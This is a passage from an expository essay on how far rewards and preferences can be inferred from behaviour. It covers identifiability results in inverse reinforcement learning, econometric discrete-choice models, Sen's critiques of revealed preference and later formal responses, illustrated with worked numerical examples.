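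A person who makes mistakes can be easier to learn from than one who doesn't, because how often they make mistakes shows how much better one option is than another. This depends on knowing what kind of mistakes they make. Skalse and colleagues find the same advantage when people compare pairs of behaviours, but caution that it relies very heavily on the exact form of the noise in those comparisons.

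Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment the same way exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. An observer with the correct Boltzmann model therefore recovers the person's complete ranking of policies in the observed environment. If the person behaves optimally, the observer learns which policies are best, but not how the person would rank the others. An assistant that can't carry out the best policy would need the full ranking to choose a good substitute.

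This is enough for many purposes. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL, in which researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. A route planner mostly gives advice about the roads its driving data came from, so it rarely needs to distinguish between reward functions that would recommend different behaviour only in other environments.

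### More environments

If a person's behaviour in one environment doesn't determine their rewards, the obvious remedy is to watch them in several. Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two parts according to whether this would help. *Representational unidentifiability* is the part that no experiment can remove. For optimal agents whose rewards depend only on the state they arrive in, they show that two reward functions produce the same behaviour in every possible environment exactly when one can be turned into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also include the reward function that gives every state the same reward, because it is consistent with any behaviour in every environment.

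*Experimental unidentifiability* is ambiguity that remains because the observer hasn't tested the agent in the right environment. For example, suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also like a square y that lies on the way. Moving the walls can show that it likes y, and a further maze can show that it prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

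An observer with full control of the environment could remove all of this second kind of ambiguity. In Amin and Singh's method, the observer first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering it choices between pairs. One experiment can test many pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The observer then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. With 100 states, about 20 experiments would determine every reward to within 1% of the range between the best and worst.

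Amin and Singh accept that nobody has this much control. They also tested a case where the experimenter could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

Their results depend partly on the assumption that rewards attach to states. In the gym example, the café would then have to be worth the same by either route, which rules out the person who dreads the gym and gets a reward of 15 from the café afterwards. But cake may taste better after exercise, in which case the observer would rule out the person's true rewards.

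Cao and colleagues don't need this assumption. They show that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, usually determines the rewards for every state and action up to a constant. The scale of the rewards is also determined because they assume the amount of noise is known. In the gym example, two reward functions that were indistinguishable at γ = 0.9 can be told apart at γ = 0.5. If the two environments are too similar, however, small errors in measuring behaviour can become large errors in the rewards. The reward function must also be the same in both cases, whether the behaviour comes from one person or two.

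Amin and Singh regard the representational part of the ambiguity as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. That is fair if the aim is to predict one person's behaviour, but less so if an assistant has to decide which of two people wants the last seat on a train more, because it then has to compare the scales of their rewards.

### Beliefs and discounting

Economists who estimate dynamic discrete choice models face the same difficulty, usually with more unknowns. IRL researchers often take the environment and the discount factor as given, while economists usually want to infer a person's rewards, beliefs about what each action leads to, and discount factor from their choices. Rawat and Rust's survey explains why this is impossible without further restrictions. With three states and two actions, there are six rewards, twelve independent belief probabilities and one discount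 factor to infer, but choices still supply only three numbers.

Several combinations of the unknowns can explain the gym-goer's choices. An observer who assumes that the gym-goer ignores the future can value the gym at 7.5 and the café at 5 and predict the same choices as before. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) credits the economist Charles Manski with the general result that, for any forward-looking model, there is a static model that fits equally well. The gym-goer may also dislike exercise but wrongly believe that gym members get free cake.

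Magnac and Thesmar prove that the observer can recover a unique set of utilities after fixing the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden influences on choice, and the person's present and future preferences for one reference option. Fixing these differently gives different utilities that fit the behaviour equally well. The proof also assumes that the person's expectations are correct.

That last assumption is usually called *rational expectations*. It holds that people's beliefs about what will follow each action match the true probabilities, so the observer can estimate the beliefs by counting what happens. This removes all twelve belief probabilities from the unknowns. Magnac and Thesmar call their version "quite a strong assumption", since it implies that people know about economy-wide shocks in advance. It also excludes anyone still learning how their environment works.

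Sometimes it is more reasonable to assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that the server's reward was 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could use the direction of each serve to estimate how the players thought serve direction affected their chances of winning.

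An observer who knows a person's discount factor can separate an action's immediate value from its later value. Choices alone don't reveal the discount factor, and Abbring and Daljord (2018) report in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that researchers usually just pick a plausible figure such as 0.95. They study a better-motivated approach, which uses something that affects a person's future but not their present. For example, the price at which a student expects to resell a textbook doesn't change how useful the book is this term. If students respond strongly to the resale price, they probably care a good deal about the future.

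Abbring and Daljord show that one such source of variation generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set that may contain more than one value. Economists had often assumed that it was enough to determine the factor. The variation also makes it possible for choices to contradict the model. Modelling people who give extra weight to the immediate present requires a second discount parameter, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) requires at least two restrictions to identify both.

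The discount factors that researchers conventionally assume can be far off. *Determining Consumers' Discount Rates with Field Studies* (2012) first estimated mobile phone users' preferences from decisions where the future didn't matter, then used those preferences to estimate how much users discounted the future in decisions where it did. The estimated weekly discount factor was 0.90, whereas researchers typically assume 0.995. A dollar received a year from now is worth 77 cents today at a weekly factor of 0.995, and less than half a cent at 0.90.

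With beliefs and discounting settled, the observer still has one free number per state. Economists often remove these by assuming they know the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. Rawat and Rust describe a fairly natural anchor for readers of serialised fiction, in which giving up on the story earns nothing from then on. Other anchors are harder to defend. In the gym example, suppose the observer fixes the direct trip to the café at 5. If they also fix the trip from the gym to the café at 5, they will infer that the gym is worth 3. If they fix it at 15, they will infer −6. Both versions fit the behaviour perfectly, so whether the observer concludes that the person likes exercise depends on the anchor.

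Rawat and Rust find some grounds for optimism, because certain predictions about new policies are the same for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. An economist who needs only one of those predictions doesn't have to work out which reward function is correct.

### What the inference holds fixed

To learn from several choices at once, an observer has to assume that some things are already known or stay the same between choices. The rationality model is one of these, and whether an observer could infer it from behaviour along with the rewards is a harder problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists several ways the usual assumptions fail. For instance, people often discount hyperbolically and respond to risk, and observers can be wrong about the available options or how the environment works. The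 table gives an everyday failure of each main assumption.

| What the observer holds fixed | Everyday failure | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function across contexts | Someone haggles with a car dealer but pays a friend's asking price | They care less about money than they do |
| One rationality model across situations and time | Someone compares mortgages for weeks, then ticks the first pension fund on the form | They strongly prefer that fund |
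| Known beliefs | Someone walks past a free clinic because they think it charges | They don't want treatment |
| Known discounting | Every month, someone plans to start saving next month | They don't care about retirement |
| Known options | A diner orders soup because the kitchen has run out of pasta | They prefer soup to pasta |
| A shared description of the world | A commuter takes the slow bus to sit with a friend, but the observer records only routes and times | They enjoy long journeys |

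## Sen's objections to revealed preference

In both revealed-preference theory and IRL, an observer learns about a person by comparing what they do in different situations. The observer must first decide when two situations offer the same options. In papers spread over twenty years, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that choices alone can't settle this, and that an observer who relies only on them will misread people who are behaving sensibly.

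### Preference, welfare and commitment

The earliest of these papers, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), concerns the gap between choosing and preferring. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) argues that the revealed-preference approach presumes both too little and too much: too little because there are other ways to learn what people want, such as asking them, and too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be just one. For example, if someone spends Saturday helping their brother move house instead of going to the beach, it would be odd to conclude that they enjoy moving more, and asking them would settle the question.

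If economists define preference as choice, then everyone maximises their own utility unless their choices are inconsistent. Sen calls this "definitional egoism" and points out that it applies equally to "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist or a class conscious militant".

Sen agrees with Samuelson that this leaves the theory with some content, since inconsistent choices would refute it. But the test is hard to run on everyday behaviour. Someone who eats an apple on Monday and a pear on Tuesday may just like variety, so the observer has to look at sequences of choices. The longer the sequence, the harder it is to tell an inconsistency from a change of taste. Sen guessed that, if economists were polled, some would say the theory was unfalsifiable, some that it was falsifiable but so far unfalsified, and some that it was obviously false.

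*Rational Fools* is best known for distinguishing *sympathy* from *commitment*. If hearing about the torture of others makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, because their suffering lowers your welfare. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. Sympathy fits easily into a utility function, but commitment separates what people choose from what is good for them, and much of economics relies on those being the same.

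Suppose two people each give £50 to a campaign against torture. One feels better afterwards, and the other feels no different and is £50 poorer. We can't tell from their identical choices which of them acted from commitment. Sen writes more generally, in a passage quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), that evidence for the importance of commitment must come partly from "introspection and discussion".

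In *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, Osmani separates three assumptions about self-interest that economists often bundle together: a person's welfare depends only on their own consumption, their only goal is their own welfare, and their choices serve only their own goals. Gary Becker's models of altruism drop only the first. Sen objects mainly to the third. In a later paper, *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality*, Sen adds that people can follow rules that go beyond their own goals, even when those goals already include concern for others.

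An economist could reply that keeping a commitment is satisfying and breaking one is unpleasant, so the utility function can include both feelings. According to Osmani, Sen answers that people often act on a commitment because they feel they ought to, and would do so even without the satisfaction. That seems true of many promises, but an observer could hardly establish it from choices, because the person keeps the promise whether the motive is duty or satisfaction.

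Sen objected that economists used a single ranking to describe a person's choices, their interests and their view of what they should do. He called someone who saw no difference between these a "rational fool", and proposed adding a ranking of rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* gives the example of a person who says "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more". They may order the vegetarian dish although they would enjoy the lamb more, because they would rather be someone who orders vegetarian food. An observer who assumed that people choose what they enjoy most would wrongly infer that this person prefers the taste of the vegetarian dish.

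Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, sides with Sen against revealed preference but thinks economists should keep a single concept of preference and study what determines it. Their disagreement makes little practical difference to an observer, who has to separate taste from principle either way.

None of this touches the consistency test itself. A committed vegetarian can satisfy the weak axiom at every meal.

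### The last apple

Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that the idea of internal consistency is "essentially confused", because nobody can determine whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside choice, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) reproduces Sen's main example, which takes place at a dinner table. A fruit basket containing one apple reaches a guest, who would like the apple but decides to behave decently and takes nothing. Had there been two apples, the guest would have taken one.

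| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| nothing, apple A | nothing |
| nothing, apple A, apple B | apple A |

The guest takes nothing when the only options are apple A and nothing, but takes apple A when a third option is added. These choices violate the weak axiom, and no utility function over the three options can produce both, because the first requires u(nothing) > u(A) and the second requires u(A) > u(nothing). They also violate a weaker condition that many theorists consider almost undeniable: adding an option to a menu should never turn a rejected option into a chosen one.

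Yet the guest has made no mistake. They like apples but don't want to take the last one, and they would do the same again after thinking it over. Osmani stresses that the guest may even be maximising, since they pick the top-ranked option from each menu, but the ranking depends on the menu.

Sen claims that any attempt to defend or interpret a consistency condition has to refer to what the person is trying to do. He doesn't recommend giving up such conditions, and *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012) accepts that there are still pragmatic reasons to use them.

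### When the menu carries information

In Sen's other main example, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and the person chooses to go rather than stay at home. The acquaintance then mentions that there will also be cocaine, and the person decides not to go. The offer of cocaine, which they never wanted, changed their choice between tea and staying at home.

This is because the offer told them something about the acquaintance. Sen calls this the *epistemic value* of a menu. Bossert and Suzumura explain it by distinguishing between the options a person can choose and the consequences they care about. "Tea" could mean tea in a home without cocaine or tea in a home where people use it. The person prefers tea in a cocaine-free home to staying in, and prefers staying in to tea in a home where people use cocaine.

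The same fixed values can produce both choices. Suppose tea in a cocaine-free home is worth 3 to the person, staying in is worth 0, and tea in a home with cocaine is worth −5. If they initially see a 10% chance that the acquaintance uses cocaine, tea is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2, so they accept. Once the acquaintance offers cocaine, the chance is 100% and tea is worth −5, so they decline. They would decline at any probability above 37.5%.

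The idea predates Sen's work. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells an example that Luce and Raiffa published in 1957. A customer whose menu lists only steak and fish orders fish. When the waiter returns to say that the restaurant also has frog's legs and fried snails, the customer switches to steak. The customer orders steak only at good restaurants, and in their experience only good restaurants serve snails.

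Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate these cases from the apple case. The tea drinker wants to avoid the company of drug users, a concern that can be described without mentioning a menu. The menu only affects what the tea drinker believes, so an observer who tracked those beliefs could explain both of the tea drinker's choices with one stable set of preferences over ordinary outcomes. The dinner guest's concern is about the menu itself, since "the last apple" can't be defined without saying what else is in the basket. Tracking the guest's beliefs about apples would not help, because the guest learns nothing new about apple A when apple B appears.

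An observer can't tell from the choice alone why the person stays at home. The person may have decided that the acquaintance is dangerous, or may have a rule against accepting hospitality from anyone who offers drugs. Evidence that the acquaintance is harmless might persuade the person to go in the first case, but not in the second.

### Redescribing the options

The obvious reply to the apple example is that Sen has described the options badly. The guest first chose between nothing and *taking the last apple*, and then between nothing and *taking one of two apples*. A guest who ranks taking one of two apples above nothing, and nothing above taking the last apple, is consistent. Thoma defends revealed preference in the same way in the example of Tony, who wrongly believes that a pizzeria is closed.

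Sen accepts richer descriptions of outcomes. As Osmani explains, Sen distinguishes *culmination outcomes*, such as having an apple, from *comprehensive outcomes*, which include how the person came to have it, and thinks that people reasonably care about comprehensive outcomes. The dispute is over whether redescribing outcomes is enough to support the idea that choices can be consistent by themselves.

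Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that violating the weak axiom becomes logically impossible if the observer redescribes every option to include the whole menu. An option such as "apple A from a basket with one apple" then appears on only one menu. The axiom restricts a person's choices only when the same two options appear together on different menus, which can no longer happen. Someone who chose from each menu by rolling dice would therefore satisfy it, as would the polite guest.

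Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a test between these extremes, in which the observer states, for each option, which menus make no relevant difference to it. Taking apple A from a basket of two and taking it from a basket of five might count as the same act, while taking it from a basket of one counts as another. The test reduces to the ordinary weak axiom if no menu makes a difference, and rules nothing out if every menu does. To choose a useful setting, the observer must already know what the person cares about, which was also Beck's reply to Thoma. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore think their repair reinforces Sen's point.

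A person can therefore fail a consistency test either because their choices are incoherent or because the observer's list of options leaves out something that matters to them. Because people can have any number of concerns, Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that an observer can never be certain that the choices are incoherent. They are just as critical of assuming that every inconsistency must have a hidden reason.

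*Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (Jullien, 2013) gives a longer version of the story, which shows how quickly the list of relevant features can grow. A guest called Mike takes an apple when there are two. When only one remains, he accepts it if the host hands it to him, but leaves it if nobody does. Then the drunkest guest at the party sees him looking at it, yells "to hell with good manners" and holds it out, and Mike, ashamed, declines. In three of these four situations he has the same menu, the last apple or nothing, so even an observer who recorded the number of apples would find him inconsistent. The observer would also need to record who offers the apple and how, and could not tell from the record which other features to include.

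Jullien also quotes Sen on this kind of repair. Sen accepts that tea with a cocaine user is, in a sense, a different option from tea with a stranger. But he argues that defining options by what they mean to the chooser would be "quite hopeless in invoking inter-menu consistency", because the meaning changes whenever the menu does.

Some defenders of revealed preference, known as neo-Samuelsonians, reply that the modern theory never denied that people have motives and thought processes, so Sen's insistence on them is harmless to it. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, judges that this reply partly succeeds and works best for consumer choice and markets, where the theory started. Hédoin thinks that Sen's criticism still applies elsewhere, and that the modern theory can hardly accommodate two of Sen's themes in particular, incomplete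 preferences and the different levels at which a person can act.

Incomplete preferences make it difficult to infer values. Osmani explains that Sen distinguishes an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, which is not worse than any other. Suppose someone can't rank a career in medicine against one in music, and takes the medical school place because the deadline is Friday. Their choice is maximal, but an observer using the standard rule will infer that medicine is at least as good as music for them, although they have no such ranking. On levels of action, Sen noted in 1977 that the claims of families, friends, local communities and social classes lie between those of oneself and those of everyone. A parent may choose a car as a member of a household and a bicycle for themselves, and one ranking may not cover both choices.

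### Removing what a norm forbids

Bossert and Suzumura change the menus and leave the options as they are. They propose that a norm makes some options unavailable in practice, so an observer should ignore those options when working out what a choice reveals.

They represent a norm as a set N of pairs (S, w), each meaning "do not choose w from menu S". The options that remain on a menu after the norm has done its work are the *admissible* ones:

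A(S) = the options w in S for which (S, w) is not in N

A choice function C is *norm-conditionally rationalisable* if there is a ranking R such that, for every menu S:

x is in C(S) exactly when x is in A(S) and x is at least as good, according to R, as everything in A(S)

For the dinner guest, N contains a single pair, which forbids taking apple A when it is the only apple. Taking nothing is then the only admissible option on the smaller menu, so choosing it is no evidence of what the guest thinks of apples. Every option on the larger menu is admissible, so the guest's choice there shows that they prefer an apple to nothing. The two choices no longer contradict each other, and the inferred preference matches the one in Sen's story.

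Once the norm is specified, data could refute this theory. Suppose the guest takes an apple when there are two but takes nothing when there are three. The norm against taking the last apple doesn't apply in either case, so the first choice implies that the guest prefers an apple to taking nothing, and the second implies the reverse. No ranking fits both choices. Bossert and Suzumura prove versions of the standard revealed-preference theorems for this setting, with tests that compare only the options the norm permits. They describe the result as a "peaceful co-existence" between Sen's criticism and the theory he criticised.

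The trouble is where the norm comes from. Bossert and Suzumura put only one restriction on N, which is that it must leave at least one admissible option on every menu. They say plainly that they don't regard every such norm as desirable, and that they want a method able to incorporate any of them. But suppose an observer has no independent knowledge of the norm and chooses N to fit the data. They can let N forbid everything that the person didn't choose:

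N = all pairs (S, w) where w is in S but not in C(S)

The admissible options on each menu are then exactly the chosen ones, so A(S) = C(S). Let R rank all options equally. Every admissible option is then at least as good as every other, so the definition selects all of A(S), which is what the person chose. This works for any choice function, so an observer can explain all of a person's choices by supposing that they are indifferent between all options and follow many rules about which ones are admissible.

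The problem is worse for a person who picks exactly one option from each menu. Each menu then has only one admissible option, with no other admissible option to compare it to, so *every* ranking fits the person's choices. The dinner guest might love apples, or might loathe them and follow a rule that one must accept fruit when there is plenty. In the tea example, a ranking with cocaine at the top would also fit if the norm forbade cocaine.

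The method is therefore close to worthless unless the observer already knows the norm. Real norms are also specific, so a rough guess may not be enough. Bossert and Suzumura criticise an earlier proposal in which a polite person never takes the best item if it is the only one of its quality. Under this rule, a guest who prefers apples to oranges and is offered one of each would have to take the orange. But if the other guests all prefer oranges, taking the orange is no more polite than taking the apple. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention other possible norms, such as a rule that applies only to mangoes and only when older people are at the table, or a rule against taking a pear after the hostess has said that she grew the apple trees herself.

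Bhattacharyya and colleagues also object to treating norms as absolute. A guest who adores mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, though they would leave the last pear. In Bossert and Suzumura's framework a norm removes options, so a norm against taking the last fruit of any type could not describe this guest. It is more natural to treat the norm as a penalty on taking the last fruit. If the penalty is 6, the guest would take a mango worth 10 but leave a pear worth 4.

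That change gives up the attractive part of the proposal. When a norm simply deletes options, the observer can read preferences off the choices that remain. When it is one consideration among several, every choice reflects both the fruit and the norm, and the observer has to separate them. (Other economists allow a person several rankings, or model the reasons behind each choice.)

### Which differences should count?

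Redescribing options and deleting them are both open to the objection that either method, used without limits, will make any behaviour look consistent. The philosopher John Broome made a version of this objection in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* reconstructs his argument.

Broome argues against a moderate view, named after David Hume, on which any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, each from a menu of two. These preferences form a circle, which would normally make them incoherent. The person could avoid this by saying that tea instead of coffee is a different outcome from tea instead of juice. If they divide coffee and juice in the same way, there are six outcomes and three unconnected preferences, with no circle.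 If people may always divide outcomes like this, the requirement not to rank options in a circle rules out nothing, and the moderate view ends up permitting any preferences. Broome concludes that there must be rational limits on which differences count, and that two outcomes should count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other.

This limit gives sensible results in easy cases. Whether someone is taking the last apple counts as a difference, because it is reasonable to care about that. Whether the alternative to tea was juice doesn't count, because it is hard to see why that should make the tea better or worse.

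*Rational preferences and reindividuation* replies that the argument has some force but does not refute the moderate view. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a decision already captures everything relevant to the agent, so it doesn't have to specify which descriptions are legitimate.

This is a fair answer for a person making up their own mind, since they can usually tell what matters to them. An observer, who lacks that knowledge, has to write the description themselves, and what they infer will depend on it.

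An observer also has to choose which differences between options belong in the description of those options. Broome includes a difference only if it is rational to care about it, while Bhattacharyya and colleagues include it if the person in fact cares about it. Suppose a guest takes a biscuit from any plate except one with exactly thirteen on it. Under Bhattacharyya and colleagues' limit, the number belongs in the description, and the guest consistently prefers to avoid it. Under Broome's, the number is left out, and the guest is making a mistake. Both descriptions fit the same choices, so the observer can't tell which is right by watching the guest and needs a normative assumption about what is a value and what is an error.

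### The guest's reward function

IRL researchers face the same decision when they choose which features of the world go into a state. Suppose a household robot uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and records, at each dinner, only whether fruit was available and whether the guest took any. The guest takes an apple only when the basket holds several. If the basket holds one apple at half the dinners and several at the other half, the robot infers that an apple is worth log(0.5/0.5) = 0 more than nothing. If it holds one apple at nine dinners in ten, the robot infers log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, which means that the guest dislikes apples. The guest's tastes are the same in both cases, and the estimates differ only because the host stocked the basket differently.

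Adding the number of apples to the state lets the robot fit the guest's choices. If the guest takes an apple 95% of the time when there are several and 5% of the time when there is one, the robot infers that taking an apple is worth about 2.9 in the first case and −2.9 in the second. This reward function matches everything the guest did at dinner, as an unrestricted reward function always can.

That reward function leads to errors in other settings. At home, when one apple is left in the fridge and nobody else wants it, the robot will calculate that eating the apple would make its owner worse off, and will leave it uneaten. It would also wrongly predict that Mike refuses the last apple when his host hands it to him. Adding features to the state, such as whether other people are present, who is offering, and whether anyone is yelling, would correct both errors. But each new feature divides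 the guest's behaviour among more states, leaving fewer observations in each. In the limit, every dinner is a separate state with its own reward, and the robot can fit any behaviour but learn nothing from one dinner about the next. This is one of several degenerate explanations that fit a policy perfectly. A researcher who keeps the state small avoids this by deciding in advance which differences don't matter to the guest.

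Even if the researcher gets the features right, the robot still has to interpret the guest's reluctance to take the last apple. Suppose an apple is worth 3 to the guest. The reluctance might be a *value*, if the guest cares about leaving something for others and taking the last apple therefore has a disutility of 6. It might be a *constraint*, a rule that forbids taking the apple without making it any less appealing. Or it might be a *bias*, if the guest is so shy that they imagine everyone would mind when nobody would. In that case, the guest may wish they could get over their shyness.

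All three predict that the guest leaves the apple. A more tempting fruit could help distinguish the first two. If the guest takes a last mango worth 10, the reluctance isn't an absolute rule. If they leave it, either the reluctance is an absolute rule or the penalty is higher than 10. No fruit will distinguish the value from the bias, though, because a guest who acts on an imagined penalty of 6 makes the same choices as one who acts on a real penalty of 6.

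A tactful host can avoid the question by putting out more apples, which suits the guest on every interpretation. An assistant helping someone who gives £50 to the campaign against torture has no such option. If it treats the gift as sympathy, it will look for charities that make the donor feel better. If it treats the gift as commitment, it will look for the charity that prevents the most torture, and if it treats the gift as a mistake, it will suggest keeping the money.

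## Context-dependent choice and the search for a stable preference

The polite guest and the wary tea drinker choose differently from different menus, but both have settled values that explain why. Other people may not have such settled values. Their choices can depend on the wording of a question, how hungry they are when they answer it, or a number they have just seen. There may be no single, context-independent ranking of the options for an observer to recover.

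How much this matters depends on how the context affects the choice. It may give the person new information, as when a guest learns something about a host who offers them cocaine. The observer can then assume one fixed preference ranking and track the guest's beliefs. The context may also change which reasons apply. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, describe a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and president have followed the proper procedures, and against it if they haven't. An observer can account for this by recording whether the procedures were followed. But the context may also change a choice for no reason that the person would endorse, and then it is unclear which of their choices, if any, shows what they want.

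### Experiments on context

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler published in 1990. The experimenters randomly assigned students to two groups. One group chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money. The other group were given a mug and then said whether they would sell it back for each of the same amounts. Everyone faced the same decision, to leave with a mug or with money, but the median value they put on the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers.

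Each student answered only one version, so the result doesn't show that any one student was inconsistent. But mug lovers are unlikely to have landed mostly in one group by chance, so the framing probably changed many students' answers. The usual explanation is that losses weigh more on people than equal gains, and the sellers were thinking about losing a mug. As Infante and colleagues point out, it would be hard to argue that this is a good reason to double one's valuation. But that doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Treating the sellers as noisier choosers wouldn't help either, because changing β in a Boltzmann model never changes which of two options a person picks more often.

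A field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998) more clearly separates a good reason for choosing a snack from a bad one. Workers chose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for delivery a week later. The researchers varied the time of the choice (after lunch or late afternoon) independently of the time of delivery. Expecting to be hungry when the snack arrives is a reason to pick the Mars bar, but being hungry while choosing is not, since workers already know the snacks and how their hunger varies over a day. Yet for the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon than if they chose after lunch.

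Adding an option that hardly anyone wants can also change choices. Suppose job A pays £40,000 for 35 hours a week and job B pays £50,000 for 45 hours. A third job, at £38,000 for 37 hours, pays less than A for longer hours, but its hours are shorter than B's. Psychologists call such an option a decoy. In the *attraction effect*, which Huber and colleagues reported in 1982, adding a decoy makes people more likely to choose the option that is better than it in both respects, here job A. In the related *compromise effect*, an option becomes more popular when it falls in the middle of the range.

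No Boltzmann model with fixed values can reproduce the attraction effect, because adding an option to the menu can only lower the probability of the others. Suppose someone picks jobs A and B equally often when only those two are on offer, but picks A 60% of the time, B 38% and the decoy 2% when a third job, the decoy, is added. With β = 1, an observer who sees only the short menu infers that A and B are equally good, and one who sees only the long menu infers that A is better by log(0.60/0.38), or about 0.46. However, a job seeker who knows little about the market could reasonably treat the decoy as evidence of what employers usually pay.

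That defence is harder to make for arbitrary numbers. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) studied a pattern known as *coherent arbitrariness*, in which a number that someone has just considered (an anchor) affects how much they are willing to pay, but their choices are consistent for as long as the anchor stays the same. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, model it with two goods, y and z, and an anchor that sets the weight d:

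U(y, z | d) = u(y) + d · v(z)

Suppose an anchor, such as an arbitrary price a shopper has just seen, can move the value they place on a bottle of wine anywhere from $10 to $30. If the anchor stays fixed for a day, all of that day's purchases maximise the same utility function, so they would pass Afriat's test. Purchases made on another day under a different anchor would also pass, but they would yield a different utility function. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that someone's preferences would survive a change of context.

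### Letting the context select the reasons

Dietrich and List try to recover something stable from choices like these by looking beneath the options. In their model, a person sees each option as a bundle of properties and cares about only some of them. The context can affect which ones. For an option x in a context K, the person perceives:

x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K)

P(x, K) contains all the properties that option x has in context K, and M(K) contains the properties that motivate the person in that context. The person has a fixed ranking of bundles of properties and chooses the option whose perceived bundle ranks highest.

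The paper illustrates this with four people choosing fruit. Bonnie always takes the largest. Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, and cares about size only after that. Coco doesn't mind which fruit he gets unless he smells chocolate, which makes him hungry and leads him to take the largest. William chooses as Pauline does, but stops avoiding the last fruit of its kind when he smells chocolate.

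| | Two small apples, one big banana | The same, plus a small chocolate-covered pear |
|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | banana | banana |
| Pauline | apple | apple |
| Coco | any fruit | banana |
| William | apple | banana |

Context can enter the model in two ways. Pauline always cares about the same properties, but one of them, politeness, depends on what else is in the basket. Dietrich and List call this *context-relatedness*. Coco cares about different properties in different contexts, which they call *context-variance*. William shows both, yet he ranks bundles of properties exactly as Pauline does. There is therefore a stable preference for an observer to find, but it is over these bundles rather than over fruit.

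A ranking of fruit doesn't help predict what Pauline would do with a fruit she has never been offered, but an observer who knows that she cares about manners and then size can make a prediction. The prediction will be right if the same reasons still guide her in the new context.

Dietrich and List place two limits on what the model can explain. If two contexts share all the contextual properties on the observer's list, the same properties must motivate the person in both, so the observer can't explain a different choice by declaring that William was in a different mood. The list must also be short enough that the model excludes some behaviour. A property such as "being this apple in this exact basket" would let the model fit anything, as unlimited redescription of the options does.

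Even with a sensible list, several explanations may fit. Someone swayed by the job decoy may always care about how many other offers a job beats outright. Or they may not care about that number, and the decoy merely draws their attention to the fact that A beats it. Because both explanations predict the same choices, Dietrich and List suggest asking people or measuring their brain responses to decide between them. They add that people may know what they care about in a given context better than which features of the context made them care.

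The model also leaves open whether William is making a mistake. Dietrich and List associate context-variance with framing effects and limited rationality, but they don't claim it is always irrational. If William thinks chocolate turns a dinner into a party, where nobody minds about manners, he has a reason for taking the banana, but if he is embarrassed afterwards, he probably doesn't have one.

### How many rankings does a person need?

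Another approach explains a person's choices with several complete rankings, so that each choice is the best available option according to at least one of them. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, ask how many rankings this takes. Luce and Raiffa's diner, who switches to steak when frog's legs are on the menu, needs two.

For N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain the person's choices. Let b be any option the person does not choose from the full menu. For each of the other options, construct a ranking that puts that option first and b second. If the person chooses something other than b, the ranking with that option at the top explains the choice. If they choose b, some option x must be missing from the menu, and the ranking with x at the top then has b as its best remaining option.

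With twenty dishes, a restaurant could offer 1,048,575 different menus. Nineteen rankings of the dishes are enough to match any set of choices from these menus, even choices made by rolling dice. But the rankings don't explain the choices, because the observer picks which ranking applies after seeing each choice. Before the diner orders, the rankings rule out almost nothing, because on any menu with fewer than twenty dishes, every dish is the best available according to at least one ranking.

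Kalai and colleagues also prove that the proportion of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 rankings approaches zero as N grows. So if two rankings account for someone's choices from a long list of options, those choices have a structure that almost all possible patterns lack.

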